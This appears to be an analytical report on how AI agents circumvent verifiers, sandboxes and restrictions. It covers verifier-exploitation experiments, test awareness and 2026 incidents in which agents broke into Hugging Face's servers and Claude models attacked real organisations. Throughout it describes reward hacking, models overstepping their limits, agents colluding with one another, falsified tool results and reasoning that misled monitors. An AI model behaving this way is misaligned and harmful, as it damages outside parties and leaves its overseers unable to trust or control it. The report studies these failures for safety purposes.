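### Checkers that accept wrong answers

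*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) studies training with an automatic verifier that accepts every correct answer but also some wrong ones. If the verifier accepts a share p of answers, and a share q of those are wrong, then the share of all answers that are correct is p(1 − q). Training raises p, but the verifier gives correct answers and accepted errors the same reward.

The share of correct answers falls when

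p × (rate of change of q) > (1 − q) × (rate of change of p).

The left side is the correctness lost because a larger share of accepted answers are wrong, and the right side is the correctness gained because the verifier accepts more answers. Suppose the verifier initially accepts 60% of answers and half of those are wrong, so 30% of all answers are correct. If acceptance rises to 70%, correctness falls below 30% once more than about 57% of accepted answers are wrong.

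Moya and colleagues identify two mechanisms that can raise the share of errors. Accepted errors earn part of the training reward, so as they become more common they have more influence on what the model learns next. Learning to avoid rejected answers may also make the model more prone to accepted errors, for example if the easiest way to avoid rejection is a shortcut. Sometimes learning to avoid rejection has the opposite effect and limits errors.

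In a simple simulated task, the share of accepted answers that were wrong at the start made a large difference. At 10%, correctness rose along with the reward. At 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell from the beginning. The 30% case resembles the best-of-n experiments in which accuracy first improved and then declined as the search grew.

They then trained a small language model to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint with the right final digits but a wrong beginning, so a model that copied the hint would pass without solving the task. After 20 rounds of training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% of its answers were correct.

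The experiment made this failure easy. The model had only half a billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and 30% of the examples in its initial training were accepted errors. The hint also showed it the shortcut. These choices largely met the third condition for circumvention, that the search generates the plan, so the 2.2% figure doesn't measure how often a model would discover such a shortcut by itself.

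Moya and colleagues also proved that nobody can reliably detect accepted errors from the training record alone. Suppose the verifier accepts 1,000 answers. The record of prompts, answers and verdicts would be identical whether all 1,000 were correct or 400 were wrong. A monitor that used only this record would raise the alarm equally often in both cases. In practice, reviewers often know something about what a correct answer looks like, but Moya and colleagues deliberately excluded such knowledge from the theorem.

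Moya and colleagues propose auditing some of the accepted answers for correctness. Their algorithm makes the errors found in audits less likely, but removes the part of each adjustment that would change how fast overall acceptance grows, so probability taken away from accepted errors goes to correct answers. With audits of every accepted answer, 97.2% of the model's test answers were correct, and with audits of only a quarter of them, 95.2% were. The right answer was easy to determine in this experiment. Auditors of a large software project would make more mistakes, and they note that incomplete or inaccurate audits can weaken the correction.

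An agent learned to exploit a more realistic verifier during work on *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Meta in which agents handle email, calendars and other apps on a simulated smartphone. The verifier compares each action that changes something with a list of the actions needed, and uses a language model to judge free text, such as the content of a message. When the researchers trained an agent with an early version of the verifier, the agent learned to write answers that caused the language model to accept them wrongly.

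The exploit appeared in search tasks, where a successful agent only has to send one final answer, so fooling the judge once was enough to pass. Froger and colleagues added a general check on the style of the text, which prevented further exploits in follow-up experiments. As with the repair to Sims's swimming simulator, one fix was enough, although a longer or more thorough search might have found another way to fool the verifier.

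They also measured the verifier's accuracy on 450 attempts that people had labelled by hand. About 1% of the attempts it accepted were wrong, compared with 47% for a language model that judged the attempts without the other checks. In Moya and colleagues' simulated task, correctness kept improving when the error share started at 10% and fell throughout when it started at 50%. The tasks are too different for a precise comparison, but the results suggest that the better verifier would be much safer to train against. Even so, accuracy on a fixed sample can't show how a verifier will perform against an agent that has been learning to satisfy it.

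These verifiers only scored the agents' work, so fooling them raised the agents' scores but removed no restriction. The same reasoning applies to a safeguard that affects the score. Suppose the company trains its scheduler with a penalty for every violation of the cap that a monitor detects. An undetected violation then brings no more penalty than compliance does, just as the digit verifier scored a copied hint the same as a correct answer. If undetected violations also let the scheduler finish more jobs, training will favour them over compliance.

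### Longer reasoning

A model can also search more by reasoning for longer before it acts. Some Gaia2 tasks tell the agent to check with the user, so they can partly test how longer reasoning affects whether agents follow restrictions. In one task, a user requests a yoga session at 6 p.m. every day for six days and tells the agent to check with them if any session conflicts with their calendar. An agent that books every session despite a conflict in effect skips an approval step.

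Froger and colleagues ran GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025, at three levels of reasoning effort. Each figure below covers 160 tasks, with three attempts at each:

| Type of task | Minimal effort | Low effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying out a series of actions | 31.9% | 52.7% | 69.2% |
| Noticing and reporting a conflict or ambiguity | 20.6% | 39.6% | 51.9% |
| Acting at the right time | 5.2% | 2.3% | 0.0% |

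More reasoning made the agent better at tasks where it had to stop and report a problem. We would expect the opposite if longer reasoning mainly helped it find ways around an instruction. However, its score for ordinary actions also rose, so the improvement may reflect greater competence more than greater respect for the user's instructions. An agent can also fail these tasks without skipping the check, for example by making a mistake in an unrelated step.

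The first condition for circumvention was weak or absent here, because the benchmark gives credit for reporting the conflict and none for ignoring it. An agent that understood the task would have no reason to ignore the conflict. Longer reasoning might have a different effect where breaking a restriction is the only way to succeed, as in the promise experiment.

The timing results show that a count of broken restrictions is easy to misread. The simulated clock kept running while the agent reasoned, and at high effort the agent failed every timed task. When the researchers removed the delay, its success rate rose to 34.4%. Someone who counted missed deadlines as violations would conclude that longer reasoning leads to more circumvention, when the agent was only slow. To attribute a violation to search, an experimenter has to check that the agent found and chose a plan that broke the restriction.

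### Newer models

Newer, more capable models do not always circumvent safeguards more often. In Anthropic's figures from November 2026, as reported by Help Net Security, Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside its sandbox in 3.1% of test scenarios, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5 and 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5. The sandbox, a closed environment meant to confine a model's actions, was deliberately weakened.

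Weakening the sandbox made the second condition easier to meet, because it left ways out that the model could use. The fall from 39% to 3.1% therefore probably doesn't mean that Mythos 5.2 couldn't get out. It may have learned to respect such limits more generally, or only to avoid this particular kind of behaviour. A low rate in one kind of test is consistent with both explanations.

OpenAI also reports that its models improved substantially on a set of beneficial traits between o3 in April 2025 and GPT-5.5 Thinking in April 2026. It found that reinforcement learning on these traits improved alignment more broadly. Reinforcement learning can therefore reduce bad behaviour as well as increase it, depending on what it rewards. The o3 versions that broke their promises came from a run without safety training, so their 87% rate isn't an estimate for a finished product.

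But newer models have not improved on every measure. According to Højmark and colleagues, the independent evaluator METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and found the highest rate of detected cheating of any public model it had tested with the same agent software. The model had used its intermediate submissions to learn about a task's hidden tests. Tests vary in the restrictions and pressures they cover, and a developer may fix one kind of circumvention while another becomes more common.

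### When the model suspects a test

A model that suspects it is in a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. Mythos 5.2 voiced such suspicions more often than other recent Claude models, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour outside tests harder to predict. If the model still left the sandbox in 39% of the scenarios where it did not suspect a test, and never left when it did, it would have to suspect a test in about 92% of all scenarios to bring the overall rate down to 3.1%.

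Models may suspect they are being tested often enough to explain the low rate. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, reported in December 2026 that in one of its tests, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. But this was a different test, and a model may consider a possibility without believing it or acting on it. Earlier models may also have suspected tests without behaving well. Test awareness is therefore a serious alternative explanation, but these figures don't show that it is the right one.

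Awareness of being tested can also make a model behave worse. OpenAI describes how a model may correctly recognize an alignment evaluation but wrongly conclude that the grader rewards obedience to every instruction, including dangerous ones. The test could then overstate how often the model would do harm in ordinary use, so we can't correct for test awareness by assuming that the true rate of misbehaviour is always higher than the measured one.

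Researchers can't always tell from a model's reasoning whether it suspects a test. OpenAI found that by the end of capabilities training, some of a model's reasoning about tests and graders was so elaborate that researchers struggled to say whether it thought it was in an alignment evaluation. Models can also take account of a grader without mentioning it. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic study of Claude Opus 4.8, in which a monitor of the model's internal activity detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading.

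Højmark and colleagues used invented documents to change what models believed, partly so that the models would be less likely to recognize that they were being tested. When the researchers instead stated a grader's preference in the prompt, some models recognized the conflict between the grader's and users' preferences as a test. GPT-5.5 followed the users' preference because it suspected that this was the behavior being tested for. A belief acquired in training leaves no such clue in the prompt, although the model may still recognize the task itself as artificial. The researchers suggest using the same approach to study other traits that models might hide or exaggerate when they know they are being tested.

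## Incidents in AI development and use

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were supposed to be cut off from the internet and from one another. All four conditions for circumvention held, at least as the agents saw their situation. Their training and their tendency to copy one another also explain part of their behavior. Anthropic's models also got around restrictions in 2026, sometimes during ordinary tasks such as collecting data from websites.

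### The break-in at Hugging Face

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability with 898 tasks. In each task, an agent must break into a program through one particular flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof. Under the instructions, an agent that used any other route would fail. From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks, some of which could run for days.

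Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research later spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 records of what the agents did and wrote. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how an agent that had concluded its task was impossible left a request for help on an internal service for installing software. Other agents found the message and replied. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on this improvised message board.

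On 10 July, one agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet and shared them. About 700 agents joined the attack that followed. According to OpenAI, they ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July and disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, and said so publicly the next day.

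About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI had trained it to be highly persistent and to work with other agents. The remaining agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, with some of its usual safeguards switched off for the test.

### Why the agents looked for a way round

For many agents, no permitted plan could succeed. ExploitGym estimates that 30% to 40% of the programs can't be broken into through the specified flaw. OpenAI found that no model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that some model had solved. We would expect this if agents look for ways around a restriction mainly when it stops them from succeeding. Reasoning time may explain part of the difference, because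 OpenAI also found that agents given more of it were more likely to join the board.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how the test generated its flags, so they could have submitted correct ones. They held back because they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that a scorer would check how they had obtained the flags. OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents already had a way to pass, and attacking Hugging Face could not improve their actual scores.

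A plan search chooses actions based on predictions, and these agents predicted a check that did not exist. Because they expected the check, they put days of work into trying to fool it rather than comply, which would still have meant failing an impossible task.

Wijk and colleagues had an AI system sort the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining the attack during its busiest hour of recruitment. An agent could have several:

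| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Seeing what they could find | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The main motive for about 60% of them was to learn about the scorer, and for about 30% it was to find solutions or other agents' records. OpenAI gives more weight to stealing solutions in its own account. I think Wijk and colleagues' reading fits better, because many agents were already confident that their task had no answer, which would make an answer key of little use.

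### How sharing widened the search

The agents could get out of the test environment because the software service had flaws that nobody had known about. Finding the way out, and then getting into Hugging Face, took a series of discoveries by different agents. Suppose an attack needs three steps in order, and each agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding any given step. The chance that at least one of 1,200 isolated agents finds all three is about 1 in 800,000. If the agents share each discovery, the group has a 70% chance of finding each step and a 34% chance of finding all three. The real advantage of sharing was probably smaller, because agents running on the same model tend to try the same things.

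During an OpenAI test, agents had been leaving one another messages on a service since May, and on 26 June some of them gained administrator access. An alert on 27 June led staff to the message board, but they decided that the test did not need to stop. After the service failed on 4 July, OpenAI rebuilt it and closed the routes to administrator access. Testing resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents were exchanging messages again by a different method.

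The quick return of the message board resembles the nearest unblocked strategy, but it is an imperfect test of that argument because OpenAI had aimed its repair at the administrator access, and the managers in charge did not yet know how much the messages mattered. On 19 July, agents running on a different research model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access.

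### Scruples that rarely changed a decision

Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task, and some asked whether it was ethical. One refused to take part. Another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset because it thought this would manipulate a real person, and the agent that proposed the plan dropped it. But Wijk and colleagues found that such doubts rarely limited what the agents did. One agent acknowledged that the attack was out of scope and then reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but none did.

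The agents therefore gave the restriction some weight, but usually too little to outweigh the expected gain. They also seem to have treated deceiving a person by email as more serious than breaking into a company's servers, which is not how most people would rank the two.

### Training, imitation and containment

Training explains the July incident better than misread instructions do, because the agents wrote that they knew the attack was out of bounds. In one training task, an agent that was supposed to recreate a software library instead obtained the original, copied it and was rewarded. OpenAI also found that the research model probed off-limits infrastructure more often as one of its training runs progressed. The agents may therefore have already been more likely to propose such plans when the July incident began.

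This explanation is compatible with the claim about safeguards, because training also selects by score. But it affects what we should expect from other models, since a model with different training might have given up on the same impossible tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol's 5% share doesn't settle this, because it also depends on how many of the agents ran on each model.

Imitation also mattered. On the morning of 11 July, after one agent confirmed a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers, the share of agents on the board that had joined the attack rose from about 20% to over 90% within hours. The 700 attackers therefore did not all decide independently. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the group. Many of them thought they could no longer pass, so they had little to lose, but others had plenty of time left. An agent that cared only about its own score would have been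 less willing to take that risk. OpenAI suspects that this cooperation came from training in which agents worked together using an official tool.

The agents got out because containment was faulty, but that doesn't explain why they tried. OpenAI's later experiments, which it calls preliminary, suggest that instructions can strongly affect whether agents try. When OpenAI ran ExploitGym with the software and instructions it gives to customers, which tell the model to stay within bounds, the model's tendency to break into infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100.

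### Claude on the open internet

In four incidents that Anthropic assessed in September 2026, Claude models attacked real organisations during hacking exercises that an outside partner had built. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it open, so they did not have to search for a way out. Their instructions also left out which systems were in bounds.

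Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for a fictional target of the same name, downloaded its users' data and deleted records. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then used credentials from one of those systems to enter a security company's database. An unnamed research model broke into other organisations' accounts and stopped when it identified them as real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems after it had tried and failed to abandon its task.

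These incidents are mainly evidence of how much weight the models gave to harming outsiders. Anthropic tested this by restarting the models from points partway through the first three incidents and changing what they saw. Opus 4.7 went ahead far less often when it saw hints that nobody had authorized the attack, so a misunderstanding about authorization explains much of its behaviour. Mythos 5 had written repeatedly that it was in a simulation. When Anthropic made it clearer that the internet was real, Mythos 5 acknowledged more risk of harm but carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

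The research model may have stopped by luck, because it continued the attack in most reruns. Anthropic also built an exercise whose only solution was out of bounds. In that exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to do something severely harmful in about 80% of attempts, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

### Restrictions on ordinary tasks

A month later, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described milder cases. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, accessed data that required a fee or an access token, and bypassed limits on its tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic notified the agencies and judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

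The tasks included web searches, scientific analysis and filling in forms, according to a Korean summary of the review, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026). In most cases, Claude could not finish the task as given and worked around the restriction instead of stopping, which Anthropic calls persistence.

The cases involving gated data and the fetching tool fit the four conditions well. The restriction kept Claude from something useful for its task, a way around it was available, Claude found it, and Claude did not give the restriction enough weight to stop. None of this required hundreds of cooperating agents. The form case is less clear, because submitting a form that should have stayed a draft could simply be a misunderstanding. Anthropic thinks clearer instructions about targets and permitted actions might have prevented some of the failures, but points out that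 people give models vague tasks every day.

### What the companies changed

OpenAI stopped the ExploitGym tests on 20 July and all work on the research model on 25 July. In August it paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI is also narrowing or removing outbound network access across its research systems. It has expanded automatic monitoring of its models' written reasoning, and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes when a monitor finds something worrying. OpenAI says this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

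Anthropic also paused some training (Axios, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026). After the October review, it cut live web access for its internal evaluations (Southern, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, 2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a program the company built to block attempts to escape a test environment and alert a person. When Anthropic searched its recent evaluations, it found no model that had broken out of its standard sandbox to reach outside resources, although models had exploited several configuration mistakes.

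Most of these changes make workarounds harder to find or quicker to stop. Both companies are also changing their training so that models give restrictions more weight, but Anthropic could not identify a single cause of Mythos 5's behaviour, which makes it harder to know what to change.

### Rates that depend on the denominator

Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before it began, over 90% joined the attack. But if OpenAI launched 20,000 or more agents, the roughly 700 attackers were at most 3.5% of the total. Neither figure measures how often an agent with an impossible task gets around the rules. If OpenAI spread at least 20,000 agents evenly over the tasks, at least 4,400 had one of the 198 unsolved ones, and the attackers would be at most 16% of that group. Other agents may have broken the rules in ways that did not involve Hugging Face.

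Anthropic's four incidents took place in seven runs. Anthropic later searched about 481 million records and found no other incidents as serious, so the rate was about one run in 69 million. But few of those records came from hacking exercises with an open internet connection. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 records in which Claude might have been online during such an exercise. It found six of the seven runs, or one in 23,500, but missed some relevant records.

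In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs (21%), according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 10% to 36%. The figure also applies only to one model in one hacking exercise, with internet access deliberately left on and the usual safeguards off.

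The technology news site The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and have the most serious ones investigated, ideally by outsiders. Estimating how often agents circumvent restrictions that keep them from succeeding would also require logging the cases where agents met such a restriction and stopped.

### Reasons inferred from written reasoning

In July, Anthropic said that Claude seemed to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation. By September, Anthropic regretted making such strong claims based only on what Claude said it believed. Separate copies of Mythos 5 were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real when Anthropic showed them the same evidence without the events leading up to it. Mythos 5 had apparently interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue.

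The motives in the Hugging Face case are uncertain for a different reason. The records were so long that Wijk and colleagues had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, to read most of them. They found that it made errors and adopted the point of view of the agents it was studying. At least 96 of the records also contained tool results that agents had falsified. The falsifications that the researchers found were small and obvious tests, but the researchers could not rule out subtler ones.

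A model's written reasoning can also mislead automatic monitors. Anthropic found that new monitors designed to catch reckless behaviour would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led them to treat the internet it was attacking as simulated.
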